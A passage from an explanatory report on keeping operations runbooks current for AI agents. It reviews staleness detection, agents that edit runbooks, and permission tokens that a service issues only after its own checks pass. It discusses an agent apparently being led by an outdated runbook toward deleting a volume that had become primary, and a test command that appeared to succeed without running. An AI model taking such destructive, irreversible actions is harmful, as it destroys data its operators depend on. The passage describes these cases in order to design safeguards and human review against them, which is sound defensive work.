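Code goes stale too. The outdated line in pyflow was a command, and a migration could change how the shop's storage system reports which volume is the primary. But the shop can test code automatically. Every night, a job could create a volume in staging, connect a program to it and call the deletion tool. The test would pass only if the tool refused. Another test would check that the tool deletes an unconnected volume with a fresh backup. If an update breaks one of the checks, the shop would find out the next morning rather than during an incident.

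These tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and they run in staging, which may report primaries differently from production. The shop also has to confirm that the tests ran, since the pyflow command appeared to succeed without running any.

D'Antonio and Xie, who ran the advisory agent at AWS, recommend treating even written runbooks as code. They would keep runbooks in a repository with a full history and review every change, because an agent bases its decisions on a runbook much as a program follows its source code.

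Fixed programs are better suited to dangerous actions than to investigations. Ghosh and colleagues note that automated runbooks work well when a team has anticipated the fault, but cannot choose a new query when the evidence contradicts the expected path. Diviner therefore uses a stored procedure as a starting plan. Its lead agent can add, reorder or drop steps during an investigation, but it can't change the stored version. These changes affect only how the agent gathers evidence, because Diviner leaves all repairs to people. An agent that makes repairs could have the same freedom to investigate but still have to use a fixed program to delete anything.

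### Finding outdated runbooks before an alert

Even if a precondition stops the deletion, the disk is still full and someone has to find another fix, so it is better to find out earlier that the page is outdated.

Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, describes a program that looks for such pages at the start of each session with a coding agent. Vasilopoulos, whose background is in chemistry, used Claude Code to build a multiplayer simulation of 108,000 lines, along with 34 documents that explained its parts to the agents. The program works in three steps:

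1. It reads the recent changes in the project's history.
2. It looks up which part of the project each changed file belongs to.
3. If the code for a part has changed but its document has not, it adds a warning to the agent's input.

This documentation system failed mainly because documents went out of date. In one case, a document about combat still listed fields that the project had replaced, so the agent connected the damage calculations to the old code. The result looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Maintaining the documents took one to two hours a week.

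The shop could apply the same method to its storage. Many companies define their cloud resources in files, so a program could detect that the migration had changed "orders-db-old" and list every runbook that mentions it. Someone would have to keep the list of which runbooks cover which resources up to date. The program would also raise false alarms, because many changes leave a runbook correct. Fixing a typo in a runbook might silence a justified warning. Vasilopoulos's detector compares only which files changed. Checking whether a document contradicts the new code is a proposal for later work. The evidence comes from one developer on one project, without a controlled comparison.

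At a company of Meta's size, no central team can maintain every procedure. Diviner's registry therefore records an owner, a version and a scope for each one, and Ghosh and colleagues want owners to retire stale procedures. Meta can disable a procedure, which keeps it out of later investigations but leaves the records of past ones intact. An owner who knows the new procedure should correct the old one instead of disabling it, because agents without an instruction sometimes guess and end up on the outdated path again.

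When Diviner loads a procedure, it also checks that every diagnostic step the procedure refers to exists and is enabled. This catches broken references before an incident, but not an outdated name like "orders-db-old" that still exists.

Some mistakes appear only when people try to follow the text. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* covers the manual procedures that staff need when their agents fail. It recommends two kinds of exercise:

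- Every quarter, operators walk through the steps without carrying them out, which reveals outdated references and missing steps.
- Twice a year, they carry out the procedure in a non-production environment, which reveals what the discussion missed.

The operators then revise the runbook. AWS also advises companies to store these runbooks where they can still be read if the agents' own systems fail, and to keep offline copies. It recommends that each runbook cover the credentials the procedure requires, which should mean naming the role an operator needs rather than pasting in a key.

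The same exercises would also work for the runbooks that agents follow. In a walk-through, a member of the migration team might recognize "orders-db-old" at once. A full drill in staging might miss the mistake for the same reason the January test did.

### Agents that maintain runbooks

Checking every runbook takes time that few teams have, so several companies use agents to write and update them.

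D'Antonio and Xie's study, first presented at a conference in 2025, is one of the few to report results from live operations. Eight operators worked for 17 weeks with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the first phase (77 tickets), the agent only commented on new tickets. In the second (155 tickets), another agent also reviewed each ticket after the operators resolved it. The reviewing agent compared the first agent's advice with what the operators had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbooks and suggested an edit. A person reviewed every change.

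The documentation grew from 57 files to 80, and from 61,392 words to 81,858. But about 70% of the added words came in the first phase, before the reviewing agent was in use:

| | First phase (8 weeks) | Second phase (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook changes submitted | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |

The paper's text gives 28 changes for the whole study, but its weekly tables add up to 49. The lower rate in the second phase doesn't prove that the suggestions were useless. The team had twice as many tickets then, and D'Antonio and Xie observed that people wrote less documentation in the busiest weeks. Some of the most obvious gaps may also have been filled already.

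The study had no control group and didn't measure whether the runbooks were accurate, so it can't show that fewer of them were stale. More text could even mean more work to keep it up to date. D'Antonio and Xie considered having the agent find obsolete passages, but "did not implement that". Some participants suggested regularly auditing the runbooks against the system's current behavior.

A new edit to a runbook can be wrong from the start. In one case, the agent generalized from another service's runbook and suggested a step to check a log file that did not exist. A reviewer noticed and discarded the suggestion. If the reviewer had accepted it, the page would have had a recent edit date and a false instruction.

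According to Malesevic and Heiser, Google's agents continuously monitor and improve playbooks based on how people use them during incidents, and can generate new ones. Other Google agents execute playbooks, so they could act on an error that the first agents introduced. Malesevic and Heiser give no accuracy figures and don't explain whether a person approves each edit.

SiriusHelper tries to filter out such errors. One agent discards tickets with no lasting solution. Another drafts a procedure from the support conversation, and a third corrects the draft. They repeat this several times for the same ticket, and a reviewing agent compares the drafts. If the drafts differ too much, an expert takes over.

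Agreement between the drafts shows that the agents read the ticket consistently, not that the procedure is right for the present system. Suppose the shop's agent had deleted a different spare volume in January, the alert had cleared, and somebody had closed the ticket as resolved. Every draft would recommend deleting spare volumes when storage is full, and might give "orders-db-old" as the next candidate. Each draft would be a fair summary of the ticket, but after the migration it would be an outdated runbook that no person had written.

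Meta's Diviner tests a proposed change to a procedure by replaying a past incident with the old and new versions, using the data available at the time. The procedure's owner then decides whether to accept the change. In more than 100 rounds, the process proposed about 30 new diagnostic procedures, and owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. The quality scores of updated procedures rose by 20% to 40%, but Ghosh and colleagues caution that this does not establish that future investigations will improve. Because replay relies on saved data, it can't reveal whether a system has changed since the incident.

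D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because it may persuade itself of a bad solution. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a similar rule for software at Google, which isolates the agent that writes code from the agent that defines its tests. A company could apply the same rule to runbooks. If one agent both writes a deletion step and decides what counts as a successful test, the same false assumption can end up in both.

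### Issuing write access only after the checks pass

The shop's issuing service already decides whether to create a deletion token. It could also run the preconditions:

1. The agent asks for permission to delete "orders-db-old".
2. The issuing service looks up the preconditions that apply to deleting any volume, and runs the checks with its own read-only credential.
3. If a check fails or gives no clear answer, the service refuses and pages the database team.
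4. If every check passes, the service issues a token for this one deletion, valid for a few minutes, and logs the results.
5. The storage system repeats the check for connections when the delete request arrives, in case something has changed.

The preconditions here are attached to the action, so they still apply if an outdated runbook omits them. The service also doesn't rely on the agent's report that it has checked the volume.

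This arrangement follows from the argument so far and does not appear to be established practice. Google's Actus comes closest among production systems because it runs safety checks before each repair, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe credentials that depend on a runbook's preconditions.

Two research designs use tokens to control whether work can proceed. In *AgentCap* (2026), each token permits one agent to take one action on one resource, with an expiry time, a limit on the number of calls and a set of prerequisites. A gateway checks the request against the token before anything runs. If the agent passes its permission to another agent, the new token can't cover a different action or last longer. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) similarly requires a token recording the outcome of earlier checks before software development work can proceed.

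*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) ties permission more closely to the state of the system. The model holds no credentials, and a token becomes unusable if the relevant state has changed since the check. A program sorts each proposed action into one of seven classes by its effects. Deleting a database table is "destructive" because nobody can reverse it. By default, the program logs a destructive proposal without executing it, and it executes one only if the estimated risk fits within a fixed budget.

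Chen tried this with three models that proposed changes to a live Postgres database, and none of them caused a loss when the budget was low. That is weak evidence of the models' good judgment, because a low budget makes the program refuse most risky actions, including useful ones. The budget also measures how much harm a mistake would do, which would not by itself establish whether "orders-db-old" is a spare copy.

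Any such design makes repairs depend on the checking service. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which requires signed proof of a policy check before each action, acknowledges that agents can't take even harmless actions if the checking layer fails. It proposes authorizing a limited set of actions in advance. The shop could do this for restarting a web server, but the checks behind a deletion authorized in advance might be out of date by the time the agent acted.
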